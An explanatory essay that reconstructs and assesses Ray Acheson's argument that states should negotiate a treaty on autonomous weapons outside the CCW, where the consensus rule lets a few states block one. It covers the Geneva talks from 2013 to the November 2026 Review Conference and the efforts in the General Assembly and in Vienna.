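# Ray Acheson's case for negotiating an autonomous weapons treaty outside the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons

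## Ray Acheson, the Convention and the argument in outline

Ray Acheson is a campaigner and writer who heads the disarmament work of the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom (WILPF), a peace organisation founded in 1915. WILPF runs this work through a programme called Reaching Critical Will. Acheson, who uses the pronoun "they", has written for more than a decade about the United Nations talks on autonomous weapons. The talks are held in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that restricts particular kinds of weapon. They run by consensus, so a decision passes only if no participating state objects. Acheson argues that this rule gives a few military powers a veto over any treaty on autonomous weapons, and that the states that want a treaty should be ready to make one elsewhere. According to Overton's *Killer Robots and the Failure to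 Regulate AI Warfare* (2026), thirteen years of talks had produced no binding rules by late November 2026.

Acheson has written much of their work on the subject at UN meetings. Reaching Critical Will publishes a daily report at each UN meeting on autonomous weapons, combining analysis with advocacy, and its *Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW)* page lists coverage from the 2006 Review Conference to the 2026 one. Acheson's editorials open many of these reports, but colleagues also write for them, including the programme's coordinator, Laura Varella, so a report does not necessarily reflect Acheson's views. The editorials are openly partisan. WILPF helped to found the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, the coalition of non-governmental organisations that wants a ban, and Acheson's programme sat on its steering committee for years. The editorials' counts of who supports what therefore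 come from an advocate.

Reaching Critical Will's *Staff* page lists Ray Acheson as its current director, as does the *Ray Acheson* page at CounterPunch, a magazine where they write a column. From 2008 to 2024 Acheson was also WILPF's representative on the steering group of the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons. That campaign received the Nobel Peace Prize in 2017 for its efforts to ban those weapons. Acheson therefore worked on the nuclear ban treaty that they hold up as a model. The Loop's *Articles by Ray Acheson* lists two books, *Banning the Bomb, Smashing the Patriarchy* (2021) and *Abolishing State Violence* (2022), and a visiting post at Princeton University's Program on Science and Global Security.

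### Autonomous weapons and human control

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. This wording is close to that of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Negotiate a Ban Treaty to Retain Human Control Over Force* (2018). The advocacy group Human Rights Watch adds that such systems choose targets "based on sensor processing rather than human inputs". An ordinary armed drone does not meet the definition, because a person flies it remotely, picks the target and decides when to fire.

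Acheson (2020), in *A WILPF Guide to Killer Robots*, defines autonomous weapons more briefly as weapons that operate without meaningful human control. Acheson uses this phrase to mean control over the "critical functions" of selecting and engaging targets, which covers when, where and how someone uses a weapon, against what or whom, and with what effects.

A weapon can fit one of the two definitions and not the other. Acheson's guide gives Israel's Iron Dome, which detects and destroys incoming rockets, as an example of the "partly autonomous" systems already in service. A system like that might pick its own target after activation but stay within limits that a person set in advance on place, time and type of target. Diplomats have argued for years over whether that is enough control, and over which adjective to put before "control". A November 2024 draft, summarised in Digital Watch's *GGE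 on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, uses "context-appropriate human control and judgement", which leaves more to the circumstances than "meaningful" does.

Acheson's reasons for wanting a prohibition are mainly moral. Supporters of the weapons say that machines would aim better than soldiers and would never go on a rampage out of revenge. Acheson (2018), in *To Preserve Our Humanity, We Must Ban Killer Robots*, answers that a machine that feels no rage also feels no mercy, and would massacre a village without hesitating if programmed to. The objection applies most strongly to systems that target people. These use a "target profile", a pattern of sensor data representing a type of target. Acheson expects the profiles to reproduce biases already seen in facial recognition, or to encode a deliberate order to kill people of one ethnicity or sex. Armed forces already count civilian men as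 militants because of their age, and software could automate this practice. Acheson (2021), in *Convergence against killer robots*, noted with approval that the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) and a growing number of states wanted to prohibit any weapon that uses target profiles for people. Acheson wants a wider prohibition than this. The WILPF guide calls for a treaty against the development, production and use of all fully autonomous weapons, and Acheson (2025), in *Stopping Autonomous Violence at the UN and Beyond*, extends the call to every military or police use of AI, which goes well beyond the subject of the Geneva talks.

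### How the Convention makes new law

The CCW is a framework treaty. Its main text contains general provisions, including the procedure for adding to the treaty, and five protocols contain the rules on specific weapons. Three protocols date from 1980 and cover fragments that X-rays cannot detect, mines and booby-traps, and incendiary weapons. States added a protocol on blinding lasers in 1995 and one on explosive remnants of war in 2003. The UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA) counted 126 parties on 1 July 2023. It also describes the laser protocol as a case of states banning a weapon before anyone had used it. Acheson has cited the same protocol as evidence that the CCW can act early when governments want it to, and so does not claim that the forum's design prevents it from acting.

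A state joining the Convention must accept at least two of its protocols and can decline the rest, according to the treaty text, which the ICRC published as *Convention on Prohibitions or Restrictions on the Use of Certain Conventional Weapons* (2005). A new protocol takes effect six months after twenty states have consented to it, and it binds only those states that consent. By UNODA's count, 109 states had accepted the laser protocol and only 97 the one on explosive remnants. A government that dislikes a proposed protocol on autonomous weapons could therefore allow its adoption and never join. If it blocks the protocol, it must be trying to avoid something other than the legal obligation, perhaps stigma or a standard that its allies would adopt.

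Under Article 8, any party may propose a new protocol. The UN Secretary-General, as the treaty's depositary, then asks the other parties whether to hold a conference. If a majority of at least eighteen parties agrees, the Secretary-General must convene the conference and invite all states, including those outside the CCW. The conference may agree on new protocols, which it adopts "in the same manner as this Convention".

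The consensus rule comes entirely from that last phrase. Article 8 never uses the word "consensus", but states adopted the Convention by consensus in 1980, so a protocol needs consensus too. The rules of procedure add nothing to this. Rule 34 in the United Nations' *Draft Rules of Procedure of the Third Review Conference* (2006) only requires the conference to take its decisions in accordance with Article 8.

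In a 2011 post on the blog Disarmament Insight, Tim Caughley, a fellow at the UN Institute for Disarmament Research, accepted that adopting a protocol takes consensus but doubted that lesser decisions do. By his account, some states opposed a strict consensus rule in 1980 but let the Convention through without a vote because they had so few objections to its contents, and they did not regard the precedent as permanently binding. Caughley therefore thought the parties could vote on lesser questions, such as which of two rival drafts to work from.

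If he is right, states might also be able to vote to open negotiations, since doing so does not adopt anything. Article 8 supports this reading, because it requires only a majority to call a conference. But the gain for supporters of a treaty would be limited, because they could start negotiations over an objection and a single objector could still block the protocol on the last day.

In practice, the Convention operates through three bodies. The parties meet annually to set mandates, dates and budgets. The Group of Governmental Experts discusses autonomous weapons, usually for ten days a year. All parties may take part, and other states, international organisations and campaigners also attend. Whatever doubt there is about Article 8, the Group's current mandate, which the United Nations' *Final report* (2025) reproduces, clearly requires it to "conduct its work and adopt its report by consensus".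 The Group can make recommendations, but the power to adopt a treaty belongs to a Review Conference, which meets about every five years to examine how the Convention is working and consider proposals for additional protocols. The Group's report and any such proposals were both on the provisional agenda for the Seventh Review Conference, set for 16 to 20 November 2026.

### The talks from 2013 to 2023

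States knew about the consensus rule when they sent the subject to the CCW. VCDNP (2018), a disarmament research centre in Vienna, points out that the Convention's structure made it easy to add a protocol, but that the consensus rule clearly mattered to governments too. One objecting state can stop a mandate or a decision in the CCW, whereas the General Assembly decides by majority. France, which held the chair in 2013, proposed an informal meeting of experts, and the parties agreed.

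The experts met in 2014, 2015 and 2016. The Fifth Review Conference then created the Group of Governmental Experts, which held its first session in November 2017. (Acheson sometimes dates the Group from 2014, counting the informal meetings.) In 2018 Austria, Brazil and Chile proposed a mandate to negotiate a legally binding instrument, but the Group could agree only to recommend that talks continue. In 2019 the parties endorsed eleven guiding principles. These affirm, among other things, that international humanitarian law (the law that governs armed conflict) applies to autonomous weapons and that humans remain responsible for decisions to use them.

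Then progress slowed. The Group was due to bring recommendations to the Sixth Review Conference in December 2021 but could not agree on any, according to Digital Watch. The Conference gave it ten more days for 2022. In *Blatant Abuse of Consensus by Russia*, Acheson attributed this outcome to one delegation's use of the consensus rule. The 2022 report was brief and mostly restated existing law. The 2023 report had more in it, including limits on the types of target a system may engage and on the duration and scope of its operations.

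In November 2023 the parties gave the Group its present task, which is to formulate by consensus "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". Elements are the building blocks of a text, such as a description of the weapons, a list of prohibitions and the duties of states. The words "without prejudging its nature" were a compromise that left open whether the instrument would be a protocol or only a political declaration, so the Group could draft elements but still had no mandate to negotiate a treaty. The parties asked it to finish "as soon as possible", preferably before the end of 2025. Since 2024 the Dutch chair has taken successive versions of a "rolling text" of these elements through the sessions, as Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) describes.

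### The argument in four premises

Acheson at first supported the CCW route. In *Towards a prohibition on autonomous weapons* (2015), Acheson urged the parties to start work on a ban there and called the 2016 Review Conference the best opportunity to obtain a negotiating mandate. In *Mind the downward spiral* (2018), Acheson asked whether the General Assembly or some other forum would serve better. By 2025 Acheson was welcoming General Assembly consultations in New York as an opportunity to continue outside the Group.

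Acheson has made the case piecemeal, in editorials, articles and a campaign guide, usually in response to what a meeting had just done or failed to do. The numbered version below is reconstructed from many of these short texts and is not in Acheson's words.

1. The world needs new, legally binding law on autonomous weapon systems.
2. In the CCW, the consensus rule lets a few states block that law.
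3. Another forum can produce it.
4. A treaty is still worth having if the objecting states stay out.

It follows that states that want the law should negotiate it outside the CCW.

Acheson defends the second premise most often and in the most detail. In 2018 they named Australia, Israel, the Republic of Korea, Russia and the United States as the blocking states, and in the 2025 article they added India. The third premise rests on a difference in voting rules, since the General Assembly does not need consensus and, in Acheson's words, "no one can hold it hostage".

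The fourth premise gets the least argument of its own. Acheson tends to put it as a question to governments, as in the 2018 magazine article, which asks whether the majority will make new law without the states that want to build the weapons. In *New law needed now*, Acheson (2018) supports it with precedents, chiefly the Ottawa Treaty on landmines and the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, and with the claim that a binding ban stigmatises a weapon. Yet much depends on this premise, because someone who thinks the whole point of a treaty is to restrain Russia and the United States could accept the first three and still prefer to wait in Geneva.

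In support of the first premise, Acheson argues that political declarations have their uses, but that states have dealt with specific weapons, from biological agents to cluster bombs, through binding treaties, which also make it possible to mandate and monitor disarmament. Acheson adds that a declaration would be no easier to get in the CCW, because the United States and Russia would reject that too. The two countries replied in 2018 that existing international law already covers autonomous weapons and that states need only comply with it. This dispute is about the content of the law of war and would be the same in any forum. The discussion below takes the first premise as given.

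## Consensus as a veto: why Acheson calls the Convention deadlocked

The second premise, that the consensus rule lets a few states block a treaty, depends on how governments use the rule. "Consensus" can mean that delegates keep adjusting a text until everyone can live with it. It can also mean unanimity, where a single objection defeats a text. It becomes a veto when a state objects in order to end the work altogether, not to get a better text. Unanimity and a veto can rest on the same written rule and differ only in how delegations behave. Acheson complains that in disarmament bodies, the search for agreement has given way to the veto.

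### The 2012 talk

Acheson (2012) made this argument in *Consensus, political will, and nuclear disarmament*, before the CCW had taken up autonomous weapons. The talk concerned the Conference on Disarmament, a body of 65 states in Geneva that exists to negotiate disarmament treaties but had by then not started negotiating one in fifteen years. Acheson argued that consensus there had once encouraged creative compromise, but that governments had turned it into a demand for unanimity, which usually produces agreement only on the little that no one objects to.

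Many governments without nuclear weapons defended the consensus rule, arguing that it protects the security of all states equally and not only that of the strongest. Acheson replied that only the states with nuclear weapons were using the rule as a veto in the Conference on Disarmament. Acheson also argued that a state exercises its sovereignty when it decides whether to join a treaty, and that this gives it no right to prevent other states from ever concluding one.

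The argument from sovereignty fits the CCW well because any party can decline to join a protocol. Russia or the United States might still want a veto to avoid the stigma of staying outside a treaty, but under Acheson's principle no state is entitled to a veto for that purpose.

Acheson was not asking for a vote on everything. They pointed out that the states that negotiated the landmine and cluster munition bans had no strict consensus rule and still never had to vote. Delegates who can vote may keep looking for agreement, but the least willing of them can no longer block a decision just by waiting.

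### From the United States and Russia to a "one-state forum"

In August 2018 the Group of Governmental Experts had three options for the following year. By Acheson's count, most states wanted to negotiate a treaty, a smaller and mainly European group preferred a political declaration or a code of conduct, and a handful wanted to go on talking. The group agreed only to further talks, because the United States and Russia would accept nothing more and all the other delegations could tolerate that outcome. Under a strict consensus rule, the number of states supporting a proposal hardly matters, because the group can agree only to what the most reluctant state will accept.

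That session ended after one o'clock on a Saturday morning. By Acheson's account, Brazil, Chile, Costa Rica, Cuba, Ecuador and Mexico refused to accept any set of principles that mentioned the "benefits" of autonomous weapons. Acheson praised them for standing firm, but they were relying on the same veto that lets a minority block a treaty. Supporters of a treaty would lose that protection in a forum that votes, though they would also need it less if they are as numerous as Acheson says.

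By 2021 the objections concerned the format of the meetings as well as their substance. Acheson (2021) reported in *The imperative of preventing autonomous violence* that Russia insisted on fully in-person sessions during the pandemic, so the chair of the Group replaced a formal session with a week of informal online consultations. That September, in *CCW struggles*, Acheson (2021) criticised a "consensus-as-veto approach" and wrote that governments could either take the subject elsewhere or press on inside the CCW over the objections, by changing the rules of procedure or "subverting them in creative ways". Acheson did not explain how the second option would work. On a strict reading of the consensus rule, the objectors could also veto a change to it.

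The Sixth Review Conference followed in December. On its second day, *Advancing work against weapons at the CCW Review Conference* (Acheson, 2021) asked the parties to agree to negotiate or to recognise that the work would have to continue elsewhere. Two days later, the parties had before them a draft mandate to "consider proposals and elaborate, by consensus, possible measures". Nearly every delegation that spoke regretted the draft's lack of ambition.

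The United States defended the process, arguing that disappointment is not failure and that staying at the table until everybody agrees is "the essence of multilateralism". Acheson (2021), in *Multilateralism vs. consensus in the quest for a mandate*, replied that this leaves out how agreement is reached. A few governments block the others or wear them down until the majority settles for something rather than nothing. Acheson called the result a capitulation and rejected the idea that everyone had left equally unhappy. Austria doubted that something was better than nothing in this case, given the urgency, and Palestine added that postponement lets weapons developers carry on before any rules exist.

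It is less clear who blocked progress in 2021 than the editorials suggest. Arms Control Today's *Conference Makes No Progress on Robotic Weapons* points to Russia and the United States, both of which have ambitious plans for such weapons. SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, puts much of the blame for the Group's failure to adopt a substantive report that year on Russia and a handful of others, "India and Cuba in particular". Cuba is not one of Acheson's "heavily militarised states", and in the same editorial Acheson cites its warning that inaction on autonomous weapons would repeat the history of nuclear arms. Whatever its reasons, Cuba helped to stop the report even though it wanted action.

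Acheson's 2022 texts focus mainly on Russia. In March, Russia refused to let the Group meet formally, arguing that sanctions over its invasion of Ukraine made it harder for its experts to travel and so discriminated against its delegation. Acheson (2022) writes in *We will not weaponise our way out of horror* that the Group lost two of its five days as a result. The July session ended with another "hollowed out report", as Acheson (2022) called it in *Road to nowhere*. In November, most parties wanted twenty days of meetings for the next year, but Russia limited them to ten. By then, Acheson (2022) wrote in *Procedural tyranny continues at the CCW*, the parties were spending hours on whether to include a document number, and Russia was objecting to the word "blocking" because it does not appear in the rules of procedure. Acheson concluded that the CCW was "turning into a one-state forum".

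Acheson's shortest answer to the argument that consensus protects minorities, given in the same editorial, is that the rule protects those "who wish to dominate and control the international agenda". In Russia's case, the record of obstruction strongly supports this. The editorial's forecast was too pessimistic, since the Group adopted a more substantial report the next year and then received its mandate to draft elements of an instrument.

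### The expert group's report of September 2026

Acheson (2026), in *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns*, reported that most of the observers at an online meeting in January of that mandate's last year thought the chair's draft was a good basis for negotiations. During the March session, the number of states ready to negotiate from the draft rose from over 40 to over 70, according to a count by Acheson's colleague Varella (2026) in *The Final Stretch Before the Finishing Line*. But the United States would not accept the term "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead.

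The US position then hardened, a senior diplomat told Reuters. As the final session neared its end, Washington wanted something closer to guidelines than to a treaty, and it had formally approached at least six governments for support. Most countries backed the draft, but the United States and Russia proposed late changes and deletions, according to diplomats quoted in *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome* (Le Poidevin, 2026).

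The Group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September. A week later the chair, Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands, presented it to the meeting that prepared the Review Conference. United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* is an automatic transcript of that meeting. The agreed elements describe what counts as a lethal autonomous weapon system, affirm that international humanitarian law applies, require control and human judgement, and list measures to reduce risk and secure accountability. In den Bosch called this "a monumental result". Austria said that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs had been lost, but that the remaining common ground was "no minor feat" and should now serve as the basis for negotiations.

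At that meeting, Russia said it saw no convincing argument for new restrictions and wanted the Group to remain a forum for discussion. Austria disagreed, believing that another mandate to deliberate would solve nothing.

### The Review Conference of November 2026

Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed in Geneva to open negotiations, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Their text aimed at a legally binding protocol by 2028, and a dozen states were willing to try for one within a year. At mid-week, the Stop Killer Robots campaign counted 98 supporters of a legally binding instrument (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). The campaign is an interested party, but Farge's Reuters report, *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate ‘killer robots’ by 2028* (2026), also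 put support at around 100 countries. If all 98 states belong to the Convention, they make up about three quarters of its 128 parties.

Procedure came first once more. Russia blocked the agenda on Monday, and its objections to the rules of procedure forced the cancellation of some formal meetings. What happened to the proposal after that is known in most detail from Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*. Magnus Løvold works for Lex International, an advocacy group, and he plainly wanted a treaty. By his account the text went through these versions:

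| When | What states would do | What they would produce |
|---|---|---|
| Early in the week | negotiate, by 2028 | a legally binding protocol |
| Thursday evening | "negotiate" or "consider and formulate", both in dispute | a "protocol" or an "instrument or instruments", mainly to "clarify" or "codify" existing law |
| Friday afternoon | negotiate | a "framework protocol", with further rules "where appropriate" |
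| Friday night | negotiate | a plain protocol; then an instrument with binding and non-binding provisions, presumed to be a protocol; then the same without the presumption |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | "negotiate, by consensus" | "an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, by 3:30 | "elaborate, by consensus" | "an instrument" |

Treaty supporters gave up the word "protocol" during Friday night, before the last round, as a concession meant to bring in both Russia and the United States. After that, the text no longer committed anyone to binding law. In the small hours, states argued over whether to "negotiate" at all and whether to mention prohibitions and restrictions. Løvold names only Russia as holding out at that stage. Russia's head of delegation reportedly had no instructions from Moscow that would allow any negotiations. Løvold is the only source for the intermediate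 wordings, but ABC News, which carried the Associated Press report, confirms the verb "elaborate" and the 2028 date, and Farge confirms that states left the legal status open.

The 2021 mandate that so disappointed Acheson also used the phrase "elaborate, by consensus". Under that mandate, states were to elaborate "possible measures". In 2023 they agreed to formulate "elements of an instrument", and now they are to elaborate the instrument itself. This is some progress, but it took five years, and the wording still doesn't include the word most states wanted.

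This outcome strongly supports the second premise. Some 98 states backed a binding instrument, the main arms producers opposed it, and the final text contains no commitment to one. Acheson does not appear to have published a reaction, but others reached Acheson's conclusion. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of AI, blamed the consensus principle, and Løvold wrote that states serious about protecting people would now have to go elsewhere.

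### The case for consensus

Officials at the conference judged it more kindly. Its Swiss chair, Julien Thoeni, told reporters that diplomacy could still deliver concrete results in a divided world. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's head of disarmament affairs, called it a "significant achievement", though she allowed that the glass might be half full or half empty. They have a point, because the mandate does not exclude a treaty. The eventual rules could be binding or optional, according to NPR's *Killer robots* (2026), and states have an agreed description of the weapons to start from. The Convention does therefore produce something, and "deadlocked" is accurate only in the sense that it cannot produce binding law over the objection of one party. The new mandate keeps that condition in place until 2028 and beyond.

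A better argument is that consensus keeps the main military powers in the talks. Russia calls the CCW the best possible platform and says that discussing the subject in other forums would be counterproductive. Britain calls it uniquely suited to the work. In den Bosch values it for bringing together states with different security outlooks and technical abilities. The veto is presumably one reason Russia and the United States attend, and the other states do get something in return for accepting it. In March the United States refused to accept the phrase "human control", yet six months later it joined a consensus on elements that require control and human judgement. The wording may have been chosen to avoid the rejected phrase, and the elements are not binding. Still, other governments can now hold the United States to a standard it has accepted, which they could not do with a treaty written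 in its absence.

Powers that stay in the negotiations also help write the text, and in both September and November they weakened it with deletions in the last hours. Whether a weak text with the United States and Russia is worth more than a strict one without them depends on Acheson's fourth premise, that a treaty is worth having even if the objectors stay out. Facts about the consensus rule cannot settle whether that premise is right.

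States banned blinding lasers in 1995 under the same consensus rule, so the rule alone is not enough to prevent a ban. Acheson more or less grants this in a 2022 editorial, which describes the Convention's decline from a promising place to prohibit weapons into a "farcical forum". If the rule stayed the same while the results got worse, something else must have changed, most likely how much the major powers stood to lose. Nobody had used a blinding laser when states banned them, whereas Russia and the United States are building autonomous weapons into their plans.

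### Rule or political will

This seems to support the diplomats who blame a lack of political will and say that no procedure can make up for it. Acheson had already called that "a false dichotomy" in the 2012 talk, arguing that the problem is political because the blocking states do not want to disarm, and also procedural because those states hide behind a narrow interpretation of the consensus rule. Human Rights Watch (2022) similarly lists consensus as one of four causes, along with the lack of a common purpose, the absence of deadlines and threats to inclusivity. The November mandate sets a deadline but does not change the consensus rule or the lack of a common purpose.

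Acheson is right about the dichotomy, as November 2026 shows. The deadlock required both the consensus rule and the refusal of Russia and the United States. The rule did no harm in 1995, and it would have done none in 2026 if those two states had been willing. Under majority voting, 98 states could have opened negotiations despite their refusal. Supporters of a treaty have little influence over what Moscow wants, but they can choose a forum with a different rule. That is a good practical reason to concentrate on the rule, even for someone who believes that the refusal is the more fundamental cause.

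In the 2012 talk, Acheson observed that many states without nuclear weapons demanded disarmament while defending the consensus rule and resisting proposals to work around the Conference on Disarmament. These states too lacked political will. Acheson guessed that they feared losing an institution with nothing solid to replace it, but thought the harm of endless stalemate should outweigh that fear.

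Something similar happened in Geneva in 2026, when the pro-treaty states made the large concessions on the last night. Afterwards negotiators told NPR that the agreement was better than nothing, and a diplomat from a country in favour of new law told Farge that it was "disappointing but could have been much worse". Austria had found this reasoning unconvincing in 2021. Consensus required the assent of the treaty's supporters as well as Russia's, so any one of them could have refused the 3:30 text and ended the meeting without a mandate, but none did.

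## Moving the talks to other forums: the General Assembly, Vienna and New York

Moving to another forum helps supporters of a treaty only if states can complete one there, and the alternatives to Geneva differ in how much states can do in them. The easiest step is to raise the issue, so that governments have to take a public position on it. The next is consultation, in which governments compare their views but decide nothing. Negotiations require either a mandate from a body with the authority to give one or a group of states that agree to negotiate among themselves, and the last step is to adopt the treaty. Since 2021 supporters have taken the issue of autonomous weapons to Vienna and to the UN General Assembly in New York, and they have got as far as consultation.

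### How the General Assembly votes

Each of the UN's 193 member states has one vote in the General Assembly. Article 18 of the UN Charter requires a two-thirds majority on "important questions", which include recommendations on international peace and security. Everything else needs a simple majority. Only votes for and against count, so a resolution with 100 states in favour, 50 against and 43 abstaining has a two-thirds majority. Disarmament texts go first to the First Committee, where a simple majority is enough.

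The General Assembly cannot impose a ban on Russia by outvoting it because, as Computer Weekly points out, only the Security Council's resolutions are binding. But the Assembly can vote to open negotiations or to adopt a finished treaty, and it used these powers for the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons and the Arms Trade Treaty. An opponent can stay out of such a treaty, as it can with a CCW protocol, but in the Assembly it cannot stop other states from concluding one.

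### The first resolution, December 2023

Seventy states made a joint statement on autonomous weapons in the General Assembly's First Committee in 2022. Austria introduced the first resolution on the subject there in 2023, with 42 co-sponsors. In October 2023, the UN Secretary-General and the president of the ICRC called for a binding treaty by 2026. Stop Killer Robots (2023) urged governments to use the First Committee because ten years of talks in the CCW had brought no concrete outcome.

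The Committee approved the text on 1 November by 164 votes to 5, with 8 abstentions. The full Assembly adopted it on 22 December as resolution 78/241, by 152 votes to 4 with 11 abstentions, according to Human Rights Watch's *Resounding Support for a 'Killer Robots' Treaty* (2024). The Assembly asked the Secretary-General to collect the views of states and others on the challenges these weapons raise, and to report back in the second half of 2024. It also put the subject on the provisional agenda for its next session, but the resolution did not mention opening negotiations.

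Human Rights Watch (2024) records that Belarus, India, Mali and Russia voted against the resolution. China, Iran, Israel, Saudi Arabia and Turkey were among those that abstained. Russia told the First Committee that the text would undermine the Group of Governmental Experts, which it called the "sole ideal forum", according to the United Nations' *Seventy-Eighth Session, 28th Meeting (AM)* (2023). The official United Nations record shows that Russia also announced votes against four individual paragraphs. Russia could only register these objections in New York, though they would have put all four paragraphs at risk in Geneva.

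If the Assembly had worked under the CCW's consensus rule, Russia and India, both parties to the Convention, could each have blocked the resolution. The 152 states in favour would have had to drop the text or rewrite it until both could accept it. Instead, the Assembly voted, and the resolution passed with its instructions to the Secretary-General. The four opponents cast less than 3 per cent of the votes for and against.

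However, those 152 states agreed only to a report, which required almost nothing of them and committed them to nothing. Australia, South Korea and the United States neither opposed the resolution nor abstained, although Acheson had named all three as blocking a treaty in Geneva. By Human Rights Watch's count, just over 100 countries wanted a new treaty at the time, so forty or fifty of the yes votes must have come from governments that had not asked for one. The vote shows that a majority can act over Russia's objection, but not that a majority of that size would vote for a treaty.

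Acheson wrote editorials on that session for Reaching Critical Will's *First Committee Monitor*. They are about war and militarism more generally, while the *Monitor* covers autonomous weapons in a separate section. Acheson (2023) wrote in *Choosing Disarmament Over Deadlock* that governments that profit from weapons have warped the institutions meant to prevent war, and that the Committee's delegates have a special responsibility to respond. A week later, Acheson (2023) argued in *Breaking the Mythical Chains of Inevitability* that governments choose war and then blame the "international security environment" for it.

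Acheson's complaint about captured institutions extends beyond the CCW. Reaching Critical Will says in an unsigned text on its website that the First Committee has become a "resolution-generating machine" where states vote on much the same resolutions every year. A campaigner who believes this has good reason to doubt that a large majority in New York amounts to progress.

### Two conferences in Austria

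Austria had begun working outside the CCW before the resolution. In September 2021 it held an online conference on human control over autonomous weapons. Acheson and Pytlak (2021), in *Austria's conference on autonomous weapons offers bold support for a ban*, presented it as a contribution to the work of the Group of Governmental Experts, and several of the speakers they quoted favoured the CCW. Belgium, which then chaired the Group, called the CCW the right forum. New Zealand's disarmament minister, Phil Twyford, wanted to give the CCW "every possible opportunity". Austria's foreign minister, Alexander Schallenberg, hoped the meeting would be a first step towards a treaty, but did not say where states should negotiate it. In the same month, in *CCW struggles*, Acheson was already telling governments that they might have to move the talks to another forum.

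The second conference, in Vienna on 29 and 30 April 2024, was much larger. It drew more than 1,000 participants and 144 states, and Stop Killer Robots' *Vienna conference affirms commitment to new international law* calls it the biggest gathering on the subject outside the UN. According to VCDNP's *Lethal autonomous weapon systems*, the Austrian diplomat Alexander Kmentt had said beforehand that his government wanted a broader discussion than the Group's mandate allows, with more states and more of civil society. Meetings in Costa Rica, Luxembourg, the Philippines, Sierra Leone, and Trinidad and Tobago had prepared for the conference, and most of them issued communiqués calling for urgent negotiations.

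In his closing summary, Schallenberg reported a "strong convergence" on prohibiting weapons that cannot comply with international law or are ethically unacceptable, and on regulating the rest. The written chair's summary affirmed a "strong commitment" to work for "an international legal instrument". A chair's summary contains the host's conclusions, and the other delegations do not vote on it, so it committed Austria but not the other 143 states.

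Klare (2024), in *Strong Support at Conference for 'Killer Robot' Regulation*, judged that most conference participants favoured abandoning the CCW and pursuing a binding instrument, preferably through the General Assembly. He listed twelve states that held this view, including Austria, Brazil, Germany, Mexico, Pakistan and South Africa. Australia, Britain, Canada, Italy, Japan, Turkey and the United States still thought the CCW was the most appropriate forum.

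"Abandoning" proved too strong a word. Five of Klare's twelve states (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Mexico and New Zealand) were among the seven that proposed negotiating a CCW protocol in November 2026, so they were still trying in Geneva even though they had been willing to go to New York.

A week after the Vienna conference, Reaching Critical Will published the editorial "Building Momentum to Ban AWS" in the first issue of its *AWS Diplomacy Report* (2024). The programme's website lists no author for it. Laura Varella wrote the corresponding editorial a year later, so there is no good reason to assume this one is Acheson's.

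### The New York consultations

The Assembly then adopted resolution 79/62 on 2 December 2024, by 166 votes to 3 with 15 abstentions (Human Rights Watch, 2024). The resolution set up informal consultations in New York, open to every UN member, including the more than sixty that do not belong to the CCW. These states may attend the Group's meetings as observers, but they take part in the Assembly as equals.

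At least 96 states attended the consultations on 12 and 13 May 2025. Acheson (2025), in *It's Time to Write the Rules on AWS Before Algorithms Write Them*, thought the meeting achieved its purpose of widening the discussion and bringing in delegations missing from Geneva. The Group mostly discusses international humanitarian law, but in New York delegates and campaigners also discussed human rights law, which applies in peacetime too, and therefore police forces and border guards. Several of them proposed that a treaty oblige states to help victims, clean up environmental damage and prevent algorithmic bias. This emphasis, which Acheson called an important addition, fits Acheson's view that others besides soldiers will use these weapons.

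In a report for SIPRI, *Towards Multilateral Policy on Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Blanchard and Goussac (2025) observe that choosing the CCW's expert group narrows the discussion to a subset of the rules of humanitarian law. A treaty negotiated in New York might therefore differ from a CCW protocol in scope as well as in how states adopt it. Supporters may see a wider scope as an advantage, although it would also give governments more to disagree about.

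Acheson's account of what states wanted is less reliable, because the claim grows stronger over the course of the editorial. Acheson first writes that most participants support a binding treaty and that "several" support an outright ban on weapons that target people or escape meaningful human control. Later, Acheson writes that most participants think the only acceptable solution is to ban every autonomous weapon that can target people, and by the end that "most states want a ban on autonomous weapons". The first version is safer, but even it describes only the states that attended, about half of the UN's membership.

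### Votes without a negotiating mandate

The Assembly returned to the subject in 2025. In the weeks before the First Committee's vote, Acheson wrote two more editorials for the *Monitor*. Acheson (2025), in *We Can Build Bunkers for the "Balance of Terror**"*, reported that most delegations deplored the money spent on weapons. Acheson (2025), in *Tech Won't Save Us*, told of pleas from most states to end the present wars before pursuing new weapons. The resolution that followed asked for much less than the year before, as the First Committee's first three votes on the subject show:

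| Resolution | For | Against | Abstaining | What states agreed to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 78/241 (2023) | 164 | 5 | 8 | a report by the Secretary-General |
| 79/62 (2024) | 161 | 3 | 13 | informal consultations in New York |
| 80/57 (2025) | 156 | 5 | 8 | a call on the CCW's parties to complete their draft elements |

The 2025 General Assembly resolution sent the matter back to Geneva, although the Assembly was supposed to offer a way around the talks there. It provided for no further consultations and only encouraged states to "conduct further exchanges", according to Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. The resolution also quoted the Secretary-General's remark that work in the CCW was "moving in the right direction". The campaign found it "extremely disappointing" that the sponsors had again left out negotiations.

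In the autumn of 2026 the First Committee approved a fourth resolution, with 163 states in favour, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. This resolution did not open negotiations either.

Austria and its co-sponsors have not put a negotiating mandate to the General Assembly, where no state could veto it. If the 98 states that backed a binding instrument in November 2026 all voted for a mandate, it would take 50 votes against to keep them below two-thirds. About half that many states are known to oppose a second track. A mandate would probably pass, though some of the 98 might hesitate to vote for one while talks continued in Geneva.

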